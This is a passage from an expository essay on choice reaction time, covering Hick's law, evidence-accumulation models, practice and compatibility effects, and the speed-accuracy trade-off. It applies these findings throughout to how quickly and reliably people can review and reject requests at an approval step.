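People also named a light unusually fast when it came on twice in a row. This could make the effect of adding lights look larger than it is, because half of all signals are repeats with two equally likely lights, but only one in eight is with eight lights. If a repeat saved 80 milliseconds, for example, the average response would take 30 milliseconds longer with eight lights than with two. Hyman's lines rise by 254 to 430 milliseconds over the same range, so repetition probably explains only a small part of the slope.

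Both findings matter for a person who approves nearly every request. Approving is fast because it is the common response and usually repeats the last one. A rejection is rare and also breaks a run of approvals. If 98 per cent of requests are sound, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, which would suggest an average response time barely above that of a simple reaction. But the approval step exists to stop bad requests, and the average is a poor guide to how quickly the person can reject one.

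### Laming's objection

Hick compared a person to a communication channel, such as a telegraph line. Shannon had shown that every channel has a capacity, the maximum rate at which it can carry information with arbitrarily few errors. If people work at their capacity, the time they take to choose should be proportional to the information in the choice.

The British psychologist Donald Laming criticised this argument for decades. In *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010), he accepts that a person is functionally a communication system but doubts the second assumption, that this system works at or near its maximum capacity. Shannon's results apply to long messages, which the sender can store and encode as a whole. In a reaction experiment the signals come one at a time, which leaves "no opportunity for the sophisticated coding on which Shannon's theorem depends" (Laming, quoted in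 Christie, Johnson and Schrater, 2023, *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*).

Suppose a telegraph operator has to send one of three equally likely signals, using only dots and dashes. Each signal carries 1.58 bits. If the operator encodes the signals separately, one of them can be a single dot, but the other two need two symbols each, so the average is 1.67 symbols. Five signals together have 243 possible combinations, which is fewer than the 256 patterns of eight dots and dashes, so the operator can send five signals with eight symbols, or 1.6 symbols each. Longer batches can bring the average still closer to 1.58. Someone watching Hick's lamps can't batch signals this way, because they have to press a key for each lamp before the next one comes on.

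The batches save little in this example. With two, four or eight equally likely lamps they would save nothing, since one, two or three symbols identify each lamp exactly. Laming's objection is stronger when the channel is noisy. To send information over a noisy line at close to its capacity with almost no errors, the operator has to spread each message over a long sequence of symbols, so that the receiver can use the rest of the sequence to correct a few wrong symbols. Laming lists infinitely long messages and storage that permits infinite delay among the theory's conditions, and a person who reacts in half a second meets neither.

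The list also includes the condition that all errors are equally important. This is reasonable for lamps, but approving a fraudulent transfer is usually worse than rejecting a legitimate one, and a count of bits doesn't measure that difference.

Hick also suggested how the mind might produce a logarithm. A person could first decide which half of the lamps contained the lit one, then which half of that half, and so on, with one step for each bit. Laming also severely criticised this idea in a 1968 book. In 1966 he had worked on a different explanation, in which the mind examines all the alternatives at once and responds when the last examination is finished. This can also produce something close to a logarithm, so the logarithm could be right even if Hick was wrong about channels. If each examination takes a random time with an exponential distribution and an average of 100 milliseconds, the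 last of two finishes after 150 milliseconds on average, the last of four after 208 and the last of eight after 272.

### Competing evidence counters

The leading alternative explains the logarithm by the need to avoid errors. *Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff* (Usher, Olami and McClelland, 2002) models each possible response as having its own counter, which adds up evidence that its signal has appeared. The evidence is noisy, so every counter fluctuates. On average, the counter for the correct response rises by one unit per unit of time, and the others stay level. The person makes the response whose counter first reaches a threshold, *h*.

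A wrong counter sometimes reaches the threshold first by chance, and this is more likely with more alternatives because there are more wrong counters. Raising the threshold slows responses but makes these errors rarer, because the correct counter's lead grows in proportion to time, while the random differences grow only with its square root. After four times as long, the lead is four times as large, but the typical random difference is only twice as large.

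How much higher does the threshold have to be? If *h* is large, the chance that any particular wrong counter wins shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*h*/2). With *n* − 1 wrong counters, the chance of an error is then roughly proportional to:

(*n* − 1) · e^(−*h*/2)

To keep this constant as *n* grows, *h* has to rise by about 2 · ln(*n* − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. This approximation works best with many alternatives. For two to ten, Usher and colleagues calculated that a somewhat steeper rule, *h* = 2.4 + 2 · log₂ *n*, keeps accuracy within half a percentage point of 96 per cent. The threshold is then 4.4 with two alternatives and rises by 2 with each doubling, to 6.4 with four and 8.4 with eight. The average decision time in the model about equals the threshold, so it also rises with the logarithm of *n*. If the threshold stayed at 4.4 with eight alternatives, accuracy would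 drop to roughly three-quarters.

This explanation fits the way Hick ran his experiment. By practising until he had a block without errors at every number of lamps, he held his accuracy close to constant, as the model requires. It also leads to a prediction that the channel theory does not obviously make. If people let their errors increase as alternatives are added, the logarithmic rise in reaction time should disappear or change. (In two later experiments, Hick kept to ten alternatives and varied the instructions about speed, to compare reaction time with the information gained.)

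The model is simplified in that it treats all wrong alternatives as equally unlike the correct one, but Merkel's II is much easier to confuse with III than with 5. Usher and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing such models on further evidence, including how long people take when they make a mistake. They believe that the logarithm comes from the statistics of detecting signals in noise and does not depend on the details of their model. Earlier simulations in *The time course of perceptual choice* (Usher and McClelland, 2001) produced the same relation with counters that gradually lose evidence and inhibit each other.

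Christie and colleagues obtained a logarithm in another way, which they think rescues part of Hick's idea. In their simulation, each signal makes one nerve cell fire faster than the others, and all the cells also fire at random. A decoder counts the impulses and updates the probability of each signal until its remaining uncertainty falls to half a bit. The simulation handles one signal at a time and uses no elaborate code, so it avoids Laming's objection. Averaged across 2,000 simulated signals for each number of alternatives, decision time rose with the logarithm of that number.

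In these simulations the decoder gains information quickly at first and then more slowly, but the total time is still proportional to the uncertainty at the start. So a straight-line relationship between reaction time and bits, like Hyman's, is not evidence that people gain information at a constant rate during each reaction, as Hick had thought.

The same work offers a possible explanation for Hyman's awkward results. The decoder starts with an estimate of how common each signal is, and the higher the estimate, the less evidence it needs to identify that signal. If the estimates are correct, decision time rises in a straight line with the signal's information. If they are too even, common signals take longer than the line predicts and rare ones take less time. Hyman's participants deviated from the line in this direction, but they had months of practice, so it would be a little surprising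 if they had still not learned which lights were common. The match is also weak evidence that the brain works this way, because Christie and colleagues describe their simulation as a toy model and searched for settings that matched the human data.

Other models produce the same curve. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* (2022) calculates the best moment to stop collecting evidence when both time and errors are penalized. Decision time again rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, but the slope and intercept depend on how heavily time is penalized relative to errors. Halving, parallel examination, counters and decoders can all give a curve close to a logarithm, so we cannot tell from the curve alone which is right. The counter model has the advantage of explaining why accuracy should matter without needing a fixed capacity or a sophisticated code.

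### The rule without the theory

Hick's law describes average reaction times, and it has held up much better than his explanation for it. Sayood cites a replication in which people identified musical pitches, and a brain-imaging study in which activity in a network of six cortical regions increased with the entropy of the task. The imaging result shows where some of the extra work may take place, but not why it takes as long as it does.

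The rule applies best under conditions like those of the original experiments, where the signals were clear, people made few errors, and they had learned an arbitrary pairing between up to ten signals and their responses. Under these conditions, doubling the number of equally likely alternatives adds roughly 130 to 215 milliseconds to response time. This increase differs between people and tasks, and can be too small to detect when the pairing is very simple or very familiar.

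Applying Hick's law to approvals requires deciding whether to count the possible requests or the possible responses. In Hick's experiment, each of the ten lamps had its own key, so his results cannot show whether the extra time went into identifying the lamp or choosing the key. When people respond to visual signals by speaking, most of the extra time comes from uncertainty about the response. On that evidence, the two buttons at an approval step are a better guide to the time needed for choosing than the number of possible requests. Reading and judging the request take additional time.

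For two equally likely buttons, Hick's formula gives 247 milliseconds, and Hyman's four lines give times between 287 and 427 milliseconds. A third button, such as "ask for more information", would raise the information in each choice from 1 bit to 1.58 bits if people used all three equally often. At Hyman's slopes, that would add 74 to 126 milliseconds to each response.

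## When extra alternatives add little or no time

Across experiments since Hick's, doubling the number of alternatives has added anything from nothing to about 350 milliseconds. This variation conflicts with Hick's view that the slope of his line measured how fast a person gains information, since the slope should then be much the same whatever the signals and responses are. The slope falls with very long practice, and is shallow from the start when a signal directly indicates its response.

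### Long practice

Hick practised for 8,000 trials and still took longer to respond when there were more lamps. In 1959, Mowbray and Rhoades published an experiment that also used key presses in response to lights. After about 45,000 trials over six months, choosing among four keys took no longer than choosing between two.

*Predicting Human Performance IV* (Teichner and Krebs, 1972) combined the results of 59 studies and found somewhat different patterns before and after about 3,000 trials. Most of the improvement comes early, but the number of alternatives still affects response time after 3,000 trials. The paper's equations for lights and keys, set to 8,000 trials, reproduce Hick's own times to within 30 milliseconds. Its trend lines give 272 milliseconds for two choices and 338 for four after 3,000 trials, a difference of 66 milliseconds. After 45,000 trials, they give 251 and 297, a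 difference of 46. The difference disappeared completely in Mowbray and Rhoades's experiment, which is more than the general trend would suggest.

When people press keys in response to digits, practice helps more, because the pairing is less familiar at first. Teichner and Krebs extrapolated that the number of digits would stop affecting response time after more than a million trials, but two years later they published an estimate of roughly 100,000. Both figures are guesses, because few people have practised that long in a laboratory.

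The psychologist Robert Seibel tested 1,023 alternatives, the number of combinations in which ten lights can come on. People pressed the matching combination of keys with their ten fingers. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) recount in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* that, after more than 75,000 trials, responses to 1,023 patterns took almost the same time as responses to 31. At Hick's slope, the extra five bits would have added about 630 milliseconds.

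People probably did not learn a separate response to each pattern, because 75,000 trials divided among 1,023 patterns is only about 73 each. They may have learned to respond to each light with its own finger, which would replace one choice among 1,023 patterns with ten simultaneous choices about whether to press a key. If so, the result depended on the layout of the lights and keys as well as on practice.

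The British psychologist Alan Welford doubted some of the evidence on practice because most studies had not controlled how often people responded to each signal. If a series with four lights is as long as a series with two, each light comes on half as often. People could therefore be slower with four lights partly because they have had less practice with each one. In van 't Wout (2017), *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, some signals appeared equally often and equally recently whatever the number of alternatives. For these signals, the effect of adding alternatives was about two-thirds smaller.

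The same problem affects approvals. If 98 per cent of requests are sound, a person who handles 45,000 of them correctly presses "reject" only 900 times. They would get plenty of practice at approving but much less at rejecting.

### Layouts that show the answer

Stimulus-response compatibility is how directly a signal indicates its response. It is high when a light is next to the correct key and low when the correct key is on the opposite side.

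*Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* (Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Berton, 2013) compared the two arrangements in a pilot experiment with six young adults. They held a finger on a central button, surrounded by a partial ring of other buttons with lights beside them. Each bit added 31 milliseconds to the response time when they had to press the button beside the light that came on, and 68 when they had to press the one opposite. At those rates, going from one alternative to eight adds 93 milliseconds in the direct layout and 204 in the reversed one. The lights, buttons and finger were the same, so the difference came from the rule linking lights to buttons. The sample was small, but the average slope for direct layouts in nine earlier studies was similar, at 27 milliseconds per bit.

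The researchers then tested the reversed rule on ten other young adults and 14 people with an average age of 78. The slopes were 77 milliseconds per bit for the young adults and 135 for the older group. The clock stopped when the finger left the central button, so people could have lifted it before deciding where to go. The time from lifting the finger to pressing the button did not rise significantly with the number of alternatives. But in the young group it was about 40 milliseconds longer with eight buttons than with two, so the slopes may leave out a little of the time spent choosing.

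People can be slow to respond even when the signal and the response are both familiar, if the pairing is unfamiliar. *Visually guided, aimed movements can be unaffected by stimulus–response uncertainty* (Wright, Marino and colleagues, 2007) describes Teichner and Krebs's comparison of four tasks at low to moderate levels of practice. People saw either a light or a digit, and answered by pressing a key or speaking. In three of the four combinations, each doubling of the alternatives added about 140 milliseconds. But when people read a digit aloud, increasing the number of possible digits from two to nine added almost no time.

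Adults' long practice at reading digits aloud may explain why extra alternatives add so little time, but an experiment with first- and third-grade children casts some doubt on this. Both groups had slopes close to zero, even though the older children had presumably practised more. But the results varied a lot, and even the younger children may have practised enough to flatten the slope.

In an experiment J. Alfred Leonard published in 1959, people rested their fingertips on small plates and pressed down whichever one vibrated. Reaction time did not reliably increase with the number of fingers involved. The link between signal and response was very direct, because the signal arrived at the finger that had to move.

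A later experiment by ten Hoopen and colleagues showed that the type of vibration also matters. The skin has two sets of vibration receptors, and only one of them responds to weak, slow vibrations. With these vibrations, each doubling of the number of alternatives added about 60 milliseconds to response time. With faster or stronger vibrations, it added slightly more than 10. People said they found it hard to tell which finger the slow vibrations were on, so they may have spent some of the extra time locating the signal. The researchers preferred the explanation that stronger vibrations feel more like pressing the plate and so prompt that movement.

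### Eye movements and pointing

Kveraga, Boucher and Hughes (2002), in *Saccades operate in violation of Hick's Law*, had people look at a visual target, look away from it, or press a key assigned to its position. Reaction times followed Hick's law for looking away and pressing keys, but the time to look at the target did not depend on how many places it could appear in. *An anti-Hick's effect in monkey and human saccade reaction times* reports the opposite of Hick's law, with shorter reaction times when there were more alternatives.

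Extra alternatives also do not delay smooth pursuit, the movement that keeps the eyes on a moving object. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2004) found in *Smooth pursuit under stimulus-response uncertainty does not follow Hick's law* that pursuit began equally quickly whether or not people knew the object's direction in advance.

Eye movements can start later when people have to choose between two visible targets. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades* (Harwood, 2025), 12 people saw either one ring or two identical rings on opposite sides of the screen. When there were two, they were free to look at either, and they started to look about 37 milliseconds later. People didn't have to make this choice in the experiment by Kveraga and colleagues, because only one target appeared and its position determined where to look.

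The distinction matters for approvals because a person may look at a single new request very quickly but need longer to choose which of two to read first. The distinction does not explain every result, however. *The oculomotor signature of expected surprise* notes that eye movements generally follow Hick's law only if people must choose a cued target among several, but in its own experiment eye movements slowed with uncertainty even when only one response was possible.

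Kveraga and colleagues suggested that the eyes are a special case because of the short route through the superior colliculus. Wright and colleagues tested this by asking ten people to touch a target on a screen with a stylus. Their hands started moving just as soon with six possible targets as with two. The superior colliculus does not guide such hand movements, so a special route for the eyes cannot be the whole explanation.

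They proposed instead that the number of alternatives may not matter when the signal shows where to move and the person does not have to choose which part of the body to use. A person pointing at targets always uses the same hand, but each of Hick's lamps required a different finger. Two experiments in the later paper *A model of the uncertainty effects in choice reaction time* support this, suggesting that choosing the body part accounts for a substantial part of the time that extra alternatives add.

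Extra targets add slightly more time with a joystick than with direct pointing, perhaps because the hand moves a cursor instead of going to the target itself. Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes (2005), in *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*, found that people reacted significantly faster when they knew the target in advance, but that going from two possible targets to eight added only about 10 milliseconds.

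### How a search becomes a direct response

In *Choice and stimulus–response compatibility affect duration of response selection* (1999), Dassonville, Lewis and colleagues studied people's mistakes for clues about what they do in the extra time when the signal does not show them the answer. Eight people used a joystick to move a cursor to one of two, four or eight circles. In the easiest version, a circle filled in and they moved towards it. In another, they had to move 90 degrees counter-clockwise from the filled circle. Other versions replaced the filled circle with a compass direction, such as "NE". Extra targets added the least time in the easiest version and the most, about 350 milliseconds per doubling, when people had to read a compass direction and then turn it by 90 degrees.

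When people had to move in a direction 90 degrees from a filled circle, they were slower with four targets than with two, but no slower with eight than with four. Dassonville and colleagues think that people memorised the answers when there were only two targets. In 87.5 per cent of mistakes with two targets, people moved to the correct place for the other target, as if they had picked the wrong answer from a short list. With four or eight targets, they probably rotated the direction in their minds. Earlier experiments suggest that this takes about 370 milliseconds, however many targets there are.

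Memorised responses can also become directly linked to their signals. Welford suggested that enough practice ties each signal so closely to its response that the person is in effect waiting to make several simple reactions at once. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* similarly proposes that a beginner works out each response from the instructions, while a trained person responds by habit. Memory experiments provide some evidence for these direct links. In *Latency as a Function of Number of Response Alternatives in Paired-Associate Learning*, Estes and Horst found that, after people had learned a list of pairs, their response times did not depend on the number of items or responses in the way expected if they were searching memory for each answer.

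A clearer link between signal and response could greatly reduce the time that extra alternatives add, even if people still compare all of them. If evidence for the correct response builds up twice as fast in the counter model of Usher and colleagues and the noise stays the same, the model reaches the same accuracy in a quarter of the time. The slope also falls to a quarter, which would take the 126 milliseconds per bit for Hick's lamps down to about 31, the slope for the buttons that lit up.

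### What remains when the slope is flat

Even when extra alternatives add no time, the intercept remains, which includes delays in the senses and muscles and some minimum time for deciding. In the direct layout that Sleimen-Malkoun and colleagues tested, the intercept was about 300 milliseconds. With the reversed rule, young adults then needed about another 200 milliseconds to reach the button. An approval step would not require that reach if a finger already rested on each key.

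The intercept can also differ between tasks with the same slope. In three tasks, each doubling of the number of alternatives added about 140 milliseconds, but the intercepts differed by more than 200 milliseconds. Pressing a key in response to a light was the fastest, and saying which light had come on was the slowest. Teichner and Krebs attribute this difference to a separate step that translates the signal into the form of the response, such as turning a light's position into a word.

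A choice can take longer than a simple reaction even when increasing the number of alternatives beyond two adds no time. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) found that people took equally long to name a digit from a small set or a larger one, but were faster when they knew in advance which digit it would be. An approval step always has at least two possible responses, so a person who actually checks the request does not have this advantage.

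Flattening the slope therefore helps much less with two buttons than with ten. For "approve" and "reject", reducing the slope from 68 to 31 milliseconds per bit would save no more than 37 milliseconds. Keeping the buttons in the same places still makes sense, because swapping them would undo the person's practice and make mistakes more likely.

It is also hard to give an approval screen the compatibility of a light beside its key, because nothing about the position or appearance of a fraudulent transfer indicates the "reject" button. The machine could highlight the button it recommends, and people would probably respond faster. But they could do this without reading the request, and would then be approving the machine's recommendation instead of checking the transfer.

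### Why menus are different

Interface designers often cite Hick's law as a reason to show people fewer options or to divide long menus into categories. Liu and colleagues found this advice in design books and online articles, some of which also apply the law to road signs and device settings. They argue that the advice confuses choosing a known response with finding an item.

Hick knew which key belonged to each lamp before the lamp came on. Someone looking for an unfamiliar command in a menu knows what they want but not where it is. If they have to examine the items one by one, the average search time grows in proportion to the length of the list, so a list of 40 items takes about twice as long to search as a list of 20. Under Hick's law, doubling the list would add only the time for one more bit.

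Even if the law did apply to menus, it would not support the advice. Liu and colleagues use the example of a website with 32 items. In the table, *a* is the intercept and *b* is the time per bit. The times assume that *a* is 200 ms and *b* is 150 ms. The last column gives the average number of items or category names a person would examine in a one-by-one search.

| Layout | Hick's law | Example (ms) | Items examined |
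|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 items on one page | *a* + 5*b* | 950 | 16.5 |
| Four pages of eight, in random order | 2.5*a* + 7.5*b* | 1,625 | 16.5 |
| Four categories of eight | 2*a* + 5*b* | 1,150 | 7 |

Hick's law predicts that people choose fastest when all the items are on one long page. Dividing the items into categories does not reduce the number of bits, and it requires two choices, so the intercept (the fixed time per choice) counts twice. If people search the items one by one, categories are much faster because people can skip most of the items, provided they can tell which category to open. Designers' advice to use categories is therefore often sensible, but the reason is the shorter search rather than Hick's law.

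Some menu searches do take logarithmic time. In an alphabetical list, a person can jump to roughly the right place and keep narrowing the range. This resembles the halving process Hick imagined, but it depends on the order of the list, so the resulting curve is not evidence for Hick's law.

Once people can see which item to select, the number of alternatives has little effect on how fast they respond. Liu and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command. Each bit of information added 4 milliseconds with a mouse, and 8 or 32 milliseconds with a touchscreen, depending on how people used it. They conclude that designers can usually treat choice reaction time as constant and should study searching and deciding directly.

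An approval screen may involve both kinds of task. If it shows one request at a time, the person makes a small, familiar choice between buttons. If it shows a queue of 40 requests and the person has to find the suspicious one, they may need to read all 40, and practice with the buttons won't reduce the number they have to read.

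## How speed is bought with errors

People can always respond faster by guessing. If two buttons are equally likely to be correct, someone who presses either one as soon as anything appears on the screen takes only about as long as in a simple reaction, and is right half the time. The shortest time for a choice therefore depends on how many errors are acceptable. People make more errors when they respond sooner, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off.

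A useful minimum for an approval step has to state how many bad requests the person may let through. A single error rate is not enough, because someone who approves every request unread is still right about all the sound ones.

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first evidence of the trade-off in choices to 1911. Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and found that accuracy varied systematically with response time. Heitz warns that this makes an average response time ambiguous on its own. If one reviewer takes 600 milliseconds per request and another 700, the first may be better at the task or just less careful. To find out, researchers have each person work at several speeds, for example by setting deadlines, and compare their accuracy at each.

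### Hick's hurried choices

In his first experiment, Hick kept errors close to zero. In his second, two people tried to respond faster in the ten-choice task and accepted more errors. One of them got 70 per cent of responses wrong in one run, not far from the 90 per cent expected from blind guessing.

Mistakes reduce the information a person gains from each signal. If a fraction *e* of responses are wrong, and the mistakes fall evenly on the other keys, the information gained from one of *n* equally likely signals is:

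*I* = log₂ *n* − *e* · log₂((*n* − 1)/*e*) − (1 − *e*) · log₂(1/(1 − *e*))

With ten signals, people gain 3.32 bits per response when they make no errors, 2.54 bits with 10 per cent errors and 0.22 bits with 70 per cent. Hick found that the information gained fell in proportion to the time saved, as he expected if people gain information at a constant rate. An error-free choice among 5.8 alternatives also yields 2.54 bits, and by his formula it should take 431 milliseconds, compared with 539 for ten alternatives. Accepting 10 per cent errors would therefore save about 108 milliseconds per response.

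People could also save time by guessing on some trials and deciding properly on the rest. Ollman proposed this explanation of the trade-off in 1966, and Yellott tested it in 1971 with a simple colour choice and various deadlines. The estimated times for a guess and for a proper decision stayed almost the same whatever the deadline, which suggests that people changed only how often they guessed.

Guessing explains the results less well for harder choices. In 1972, Swensson asked people which of two tilted rectangles was longer and excluded the trials on which they had probably guessed. Accuracy on the remaining trials still varied with response time. Guessing also does not easily explain Hick's result. Someone who guesses on half the trials in a ten-choice task makes 45 per cent errors and saves half of the time that constant guessing would save. But by the formula above they gain only 0.90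 bits, losing nearly three-quarters of the information.

### Collecting evidence up to a threshold

Most researchers now explain the trade-off with models in which evidence builds up to a threshold, like the competing counters of Usher and colleagues. The standard version for two alternatives is the drift-diffusion model, which uses one running total instead of a counter for each response.

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, tested a simple form of this model with moving dots. Some dots moved together to the left or right, while the others jumped to random positions. People judged the direction and looked towards a target on that side.

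In the model, the total starts at zero. Evidence for "right" pushes it up and evidence for "left" pushes it down. The evidence is noisy, so the total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the correct side. It drifts faster when more dots move together. The person looks right if the total first reaches an upper threshold, *A*, and left if it first reaches the lower one, −*A*. The response time is the time the total takes to reach a threshold plus a fixed time for sensing the dots and moving the eyes.

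The model gives the proportion of correct responses, *P*, and the mean response time, *T*, as:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*Av*))

*T* = (*A*/*v*) · tanh(*Av*) + *r*

Here *v* is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up relative to the noise, and *r* is the time for sensing and moving. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as *Av* increases.

Suppose *v* is 1.6 and *r* is 0.3 seconds, which are realistic values for a practised person making a hard judgement, in which only about 6 per cent of the dots move together. The table shows the results at four thresholds.

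| Threshold (*A*) | Correct (%) | Mean decision time (ms) | Mean response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 83.2 | 208 | 508 |
| 1.0 | 96.1 | 576 | 876 |
| 1.5 | 99.2 | 922 | 1,222 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 saves 368 milliseconds per response, but errors rise from about 4 to 17 in 100. Further gains in accuracy also take more time as accuracy improves. The first 208 milliseconds of deciding increase accuracy by 33 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 takes another 346 milliseconds and adds only 3 points.

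When the signal is clear, taking longer to decide improves accuracy much less. If half the dots moved together, *v* would be about 12.8. Even at a threshold of 0.5, the person would then decide in only 39 milliseconds and be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the response time would be *r*.

As more dots move together, people respond faster and more accurately, and the model also predicts that accuracy will improve first. The proportion of dots moving together that brings response time halfway to its minimum should be about 3.5 times the proportion that brings accuracy halfway from chance to perfect. Across six people, including Palmer and Huk, the ratio averaged 3.4.

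In a second experiment, Palmer and Huk aimed for average response times of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest trials. As the target time increased, the thresholds that best fitted their responses rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, and decision time on the hardest trials rose from 0.25 to 1.7 seconds. The time for sensing and moving stayed at about 0.3 seconds. This is good evidence that people become more careful mainly by raising the threshold. However, both participants knew the theory, and the ratio fell to an average of 3.0.

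Bogacz, Brown and colleagues explain in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006) that when evidence arrives at the same rate, no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in less time on average. A person who already decides this way can become faster without making more errors only if the evidence becomes clearer or sensing and moving take less time.

The best threshold depends on how serious errors are. Bogacz and colleagues show that a single threshold maximises the number of correct responses per unit of time. With a one-second pause after each response, the person in the table would give about 33 correct answers a minute at a threshold of 0.5, 31 at 1.0 and 27 at 1.5. If they earned a fixed amount for each correct answer and lost nothing for mistakes, they would earn more at 0.5 than at any of the other three thresholds, even though 17 per cent of their answers would be wrong.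 Paying reviewers this way would encourage them to answer quickly and let more bad requests through.

### Forcing a response at a set moment

The 0.3 seconds for sensing and moving is surprisingly long, since signals take only about a tenth of a second in total to reach the visual cortex and to travel from the motor cortex to the hand. People seem to spend some of the remaining time waiting. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set when people must respond and vary how long they have seen the signal by then.

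Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer published one such experiment in 2016 and defended it against a critic in *Response to Weinberg Journal Club*. Ten people moved one hand towards one of eight targets arranged in a circle. When they could start as soon as they were ready, they took an average of 212 milliseconds to start moving, after the researchers subtracted equipment delays.

In the other condition, people heard four tones half a second apart and had to start moving on the fourth. The target appeared up to 300 milliseconds before that tone, so they sometimes had to move before they could use it. On a few trials no target appeared and they had to move anyway, which discouraged them from waiting for one.

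With too little time, people moved in arbitrary directions. Their accuracy rose steeply as viewing time increased from 100 to 150 milliseconds. Haith and colleagues estimated that the correct movement was ready after about 130 milliseconds on average, roughly 80 milliseconds before people chose to start. One participant, who normally took 201 milliseconds, consistently reached towards the correct target after 170.

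People might have guessed a target and delayed the movement if the guess was wrong, which would make them look accurate too early. Their guesses favoured certain directions, so as a check, the researchers measured when this preference disappeared. This measure does not depend on how many guesses were right. The two methods gave almost the same preparation time, 129 and 132 milliseconds.

Haith and colleagues argue that people wait, even when told to be fast, because they cannot start a movement at the exact moment it becomes ready. Preparing and starting are separate processes, and the time each takes varies from trial to trial. The participant who started moving after 201 milliseconds on average (standard deviation 28) needed an average of 132 milliseconds to prepare (standard deviation 19). If the two times are independent and normally distributed, about 2 per cent of this person's movements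 start before they are ready. Starting 35 milliseconds earlier on average would raise that to about 16 per cent.

A second experiment confirmed that shortening the wait causes errors. A generous deadline of 900 milliseconds made people 8 milliseconds faster and no less accurate. As the deadline shrank to 186 milliseconds, the average reaction time fell by another 60 milliseconds to 146, but errors rose from 3 to 24 per cent.

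The critic, Weinberg, argued that when a movement starts must depend partly on how well prepared it is, because people take longer over harder tasks. Haith and colleagues replied that, if so, people would rarely start too early, but they sometimes did, even without a deadline. They also pointed to an earlier experiment on a harder decision, in which the time not spent deciding was 82 milliseconds longer when people chose their own moment to respond. This is close to the 78 milliseconds they had measured, although the match could be a coincidence because the tasks differed.

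People may wait before responding partly out of habit. Wong, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations*, found that the reaction time required in an earlier task influenced people's later reaction times. This complicates Donders's method of subtracting one average reaction time from another, because if people wait longer before starting in one task, the difference includes that extra waiting as well as any extra thinking.

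### Starting to move before the signal

Terrence Stanford and colleagues developed a similar test for eye movements, the compelled-saccade task. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works with monkeys. The monkey looks at a coloured spot with a yellow dot on either side. When the spot disappears, the monkey has to look at one of the dots straight away, but the dots don't change colour to show which one matches the spot until 50 to 250 milliseconds later. The monkey gets no reward if it takes too long, so it starts preparing an eye movement before it knows the answer.

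The time a monkey had to use the colours is its reaction time minus the delay before the colour change. The two monkeys were halfway between chance and their maximum accuracy after 134 and 157 milliseconds of this time. The middle half of the rise in accuracy, from 62.5 to 87.5 per cent correct, took only 24 and 40 milliseconds. But the colours had to be visible for about 100 milliseconds before accuracy began to improve, so choosing between them took much longer than the rise itself.

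People show a similar pattern. In *Voluntary and involuntary contributions to perceptually guided saccadic choices* (Salinas, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019), six people had to look away from a bright cue that appeared on the left or right. Their accuracy was at chance if their eyes moved within 90 milliseconds of the cue. Between about 100 and 140 milliseconds it was much worse than chance, because the cue drew their eyes towards it on almost every trial. Accuracy then rose from 25 to 75 per cent within 18 milliseconds, and every participant eventually reached at least 97 per cent. *Exogenous capture accounts for fundamental differences between pro- and antisaccade performance* reports a later experiment with ten people, in which accuracy was close to 100 per cent after about 200 milliseconds.

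A conspicuous object can cause the same kind of mistake when the task is to match a colour. In *Stimulus salience conflicts and colludes with endogenous goals during urgent choices*, Oor, Stanford and Salinas (2023) tested three monkeys and sometimes made one of the two dots larger. When both dots were the same size, accuracy began to rise above chance after about 110 milliseconds. When the wrong dot was larger, the monkeys often looked at it if they had seen the colours for only 75 to 125 milliseconds. A large, bright "approve" button might attract hurried responses in the same way, though button presses are slower than eye movements and leave more time to correct a wrong impulse.

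These experiments suggest that information from a clear signal can start to guide a choice after roughly 100 to 130 milliseconds and make it almost error-free after about 200. These times apply to simple signals, such as a colour or a position, and to people or animals who have to move whether or not they are ready. People typically start reaching towards a visible target after 200 to 250 milliseconds, but in *Preparation of Movement*, Haith and Bestmann (2018) point out that reaction times were around 500 to 700 milliseconds in tasks where people had to work out the movement from letters.

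An approval system could force a response in the same way, by requiring a button press one second after each request appears. It would then get every response on time, including guesses from people who were still reading.

### Recognising an animal in a photograph

People can also very quickly recognise things much more complicated than coloured dots. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond only if they saw an animal. People were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds, and a few responses took less than 300.

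The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the signals over the front of the head began to differ between photographs with an animal and those without. The researchers concluded that the visual processing for this task can take less than 150 milliseconds. But the recordings are averages over many trials, so they show that the brain had begun to tell the two kinds of photograph apart by then, not that it had finished in every case. The median response came almost 300 milliseconds after the signals began to differ.

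Eye movements are faster. In a later version of the task, people looked towards a photograph containing an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds. This is the minimum rather than the typical time, so the 94 per cent accuracy from the original experiment does not apply to it.

Practice seems to make little difference to the speed of recognition. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on the same photographs for three weeks. The participants categorised new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen adds that this early recognition does not lead directly to conscious perception, so someone may respond to an animal before they can describe it.

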